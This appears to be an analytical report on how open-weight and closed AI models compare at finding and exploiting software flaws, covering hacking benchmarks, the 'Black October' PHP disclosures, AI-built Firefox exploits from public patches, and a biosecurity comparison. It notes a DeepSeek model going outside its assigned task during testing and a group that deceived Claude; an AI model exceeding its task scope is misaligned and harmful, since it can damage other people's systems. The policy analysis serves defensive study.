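In November the testing company Vals compared an unnamed DeepSeek model with the restricted Daybreak version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's summary of a WIRED report, OpenAI's model achieved about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's 73%. In the harder network, where the models had to go through one company to reach another, OpenAI's model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek's scored 21. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* gives the overall figures as averages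 of the two tests. If so, DeepSeek's model did slightly better in the easier network, by about 78% to 75%.

An attempt with DeepSeek cost two to three dollars, compared with 17 to 46 dollars for OpenAI's model. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, thinks the low price gives defenders a strong reason to use open models. Attackers have the same reason, since they can make about ten attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with OpenAI's model.

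Open models did even better in a test by A Security, an Israeli firm that planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models tested, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test did not include the restricted models that closed developers reserve for defenders. DeepSeek also went outside its assigned task more often than the other models. This is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because a defender testing a live system could damage someone else's system.

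### From lag to exposure

A lag is useful to defenders only if they act within it. Suppose that a closed model first makes it possible to find a certain flaw, that an open model can do the same L months later, and that the owner of a system takes T months to find the flaw, fix it and install the fix. The system is then exposed to users of the open model for

T − L months,

or not at all if T is smaller than L. With a lag of five months, a system patched in three months is never exposed, and one patched in nine months is exposed for four. The table repeats the calculation for the shortest lag AISI found in 2026 and the longest it found in 2025.

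| Time to patch | Exposure with a 4-month lag | With a 5-month lag | With a 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None | None |
| 6 months | 2 months | 1 month | None |
| 9 months | 5 months | 4 months | None |
| 12 months | 8 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| Never | Permanent | Permanent | Permanent |

A shorter lag does not affect an organisation that patches everything within three months. But an organisation that takes nine months to patch goes from no exposure to five months of exposure, even though it patches as quickly as before.

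The last row describes real systems. GitLab's *Kritische Lücke PHP2Shell* (2026) listed the fixes available on 22 October for a serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, would not fix PHP 7.2 and 7.3 because it no longer supported them. Owners of Red Hat servers running those versions have to replace the software or stay vulnerable, however long the lag is.

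The formula assumes that attackers cannot use closed models, but the group that deceived Claude in 2025 used one. It also assumes that attackers have to find flaws themselves, but they often learn about them from the people who fix them.

### Black October

Between 16 and 23 October 2026, researchers and companies disclosed so many serious flaws that people online began to call the month "Black October". The most alarming was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that could let a stranger run commands on a PHP server. Sundararajan's *Black October* explains that people had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but had never managed to build one. Two companies found PHP2Shell with AI. Calif used OpenAI's frontier models, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, used in-house ones.

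Someone leaked details before the fix was ready, so the volunteers doing much of the repair work had to race the attackers. The head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, said attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions.

Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* records when fixes came out and when attacks followed.

| Software | Fix released | Known attacks |
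|---|---|---|
| PHP (PHP2Shell) | 21 October | First attempt on 17 October, before the fix |
| Brotli, a compression library | 21 October | On the US government's list of exploited flaws by 27 October |
| GitLab, a platform for storing code | 12 October | Attackers targeted the Alpine Linux project on 20 and 21 October |
| GitLab, a separate flaw | 21 October | None reported |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | On the US list by 20 October, and confirmed by Plex |

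Almost all the gaps between fix and attack were far shorter than five months. Arghire (2026) reported in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* that attackers in September had started using another GitLab flaw only one day after it became public. In the Plex case, by contrast, the fix had been available for about eleven weeks when the US government listed the flaws, so anyone who had installed updates within two months was safe.

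Defenders used frontier models to find the PHP flaws in Black October, so the episode is limited evidence about open weights. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that a rise in disclosures does not mean an equal rise in successful attacks. Wiz had seen no successful end-to-end PHP2Shell attack in its own data, though another research team found that an attacker had taken over 24 firewalls in four countries. That team saw signs of AI-assisted tools but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the attack.

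Hacktron also tested whether models could adapt the PHP attack to a new target, which is difficult because each server arranges its memory differently. Frontier models succeeded in hours, but the open models it tested never did. In October, open models' lag behind frontier models still protected people from attacks using this flaw, at least by attackers without access to a closed model.

### Attacks built from published fixes

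Firefox's source code is public, so when Mozilla fixes a flaw, anyone can see the corrected code before most users have received the update. This delay is called the patch gap. During it, an attacker can compare the old and new code, work out the flaw, and attack people who haven't updated. This used to take a skilled person a lot of time.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could build attacks on Firefox. For each version, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack would have let an attacker read files on a person's computer just by getting them to open a web page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each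 success cost about 1,000 dollars in computing.

That price excludes preparation. The team spent more than 100,000 dollars in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. A criminal group would have to pay for something similar, though only once.

Firefox isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and the published fixes alone were also not enough for GLM-5.3 to get past this in the most recent versions. It had to combine a flaw it had learned from a fix with another that nobody had published. Defenders gained a little from this work with an open model, because the researchers reported the second flaw and Mozilla closed it on 27 October, which should make the next attack harder.

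The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, at a similar cost. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic did get a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to build an attack on Chrome for $20.40, with eight hours of running time and 20 minutes of human work. But Anthropic gave the model public information about flaws that researchers had already disclosed, so the model did not have to infer them from changes in the code.

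The exposure formula also works here, measured in days. If a fix is visible for seven days before the update ships, and an attacker needs two days to build an attack, users are exposed for five days plus the time they take to install the update. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. Mozilla also keeps some tests secret until the update is out, because the tests can reveal how to trigger a flaw. Thomas reports in *Firefox* that Mozilla also plans to stagger its fixes, so that clues to flaws in successive layers of defence do not appear at the same time.

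The patch gap, the delay between a fix becoming public and users receiving it, complicates the case for giving defenders the best models first. Each flaw that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox leads to a fix, which gives attackers a clue about the flaw. With enough clues, an attacker can exploit the flaw using a weaker model than the one that found it. Defenders still benefit overall if they ship the fix quickly, but a large number of slow fixes could leave users worse off for a time.

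The researchers did all of this through hosted services, including Z.ai's own, so they did not need to download GLM-5.3. No provider refused them. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

### Lambert's prediction

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long defended open models, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more cybersecurity incidents, but thought the result would look more like an acceleration of existing trends than a sudden jump in risk. As evidence he cited GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed.

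He was replying to strong warnings. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

After Black October, Lambert (2026) partly changed his mind in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still largely stood by the prediction, but was nervous about it and stressed that he is not a security expert. He now expected an expensive and forced change in how the whole industry maintains software, for which "fine" was perhaps the wrong word. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had warned of instability without predicting catastrophe. He noted that the Firefox attack was only one step towards real harm, since an attacker would still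 have to get people to visit the page.

Some critics told him that they had never predicted a true disaster. That is true of many of them, but not of Wiblin. Others disagree about how much open models help defenders. The Next Web reported that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, claims a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, and that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated.

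A more basic problem with Lambert's comparison is that defenders had more than four months to prepare. Between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, they used Mythos and similar models to fix their software. An accidental release in April would have given attackers the same abilities before that work had begun. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so defenders would also have had less reason to expect it. A quiet September is therefore some evidence that the delay worked, and weaker evidence that it was unnecessary.

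It is also uncertain whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos. The two had similar results in Anthropic's tests on part of Chrome, where GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. But Barry's lag of six to seven months, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 about level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos appeared. A month or two is also a short time to look for harm, particularly from attackers who run a model privately and leave no records.

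Astral Codex Ten expects more damage than Lambert does, with criminals using open models to cause billions of dollars in losses, but it would still wait for that damage before restricting the models. It reasons that society can withstand the harm from hacking and learn from it. This argument is fairly convincing for stolen card numbers but less so for a power station, where the first serious attack could kill people. In a test described by Help Net Security, a frontier model explored a mock power plant and found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the plant's protective equipment.

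### Software and vaccines

The July letter claims that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The evidence supports this for cybersecurity. Hugging Face needed such a model during an attack, and the 13 firms with early access to Mythos found many more of their own flaws.

The evidence is weaker for the further claim that publishing weights helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Mozilla can already use a better model than GLM-5.3, so the release of the weights added little to its defences. An attacker who cannot get into a vetted programme gained much more. Among defenders, the release mainly helps organisations that are also shut out of those programmes but have the staff to act on what a model finds. A charity without a security team benefits mostly by installing fixes that others have made.

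Even so, defenders who act quickly have an advantage in software. They can run a model on their own code before anyone attacks it, fix the flaws they find, and copy the fixes to millions of machines in a day at almost no cost.

None of this is true of a virus that infects people. If a laboratory used a model to work out how to make a virus more dangerous, that would not remove the danger, and publishing the result would help the next attacker. Defenders cannot prepare a vaccine in advance without knowing which virus to expect. Once they have developed one, they still have to test it on people, manufacture it and vaccinate people individually.

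Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain approved the first widely tested vaccine eleven months later. Giving half the world's population a full initial course took about another year. Amodei's claim that a population would need years to defend itself is therefore reasonable, even if AI shortens some of the laboratory work.

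The other half of Amodei's claim, that an attacker could move quickly, has much less support. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices, but it does not refute him because he was writing about more capable models. Still, the asymmetry he describes becomes dangerous only when a model lets someone carry out an attack they otherwise could not.

Some biological defences would work against many viruses and do not have to wait for the right vaccine. DNA suppliers can screen orders, and hospitals can stock masks and improve ventilation. A few months' warning from a closed model could be enough to start this work, though probably not to finish it. AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag applies only to hacking, so the warning time in biology could be longer or shorter.

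The exact lag would matter less for a virus than for software. Even if defenders knew from the first day which virus to protect against, and protected half the population in 23 months, as with Covid-19, a ten-month lag would leave 13 months of exposure and a four-month lag would leave 19. For software that takes nine months to patch, a ten-month lag would leave no exposure and a four-month lag would leave five months.
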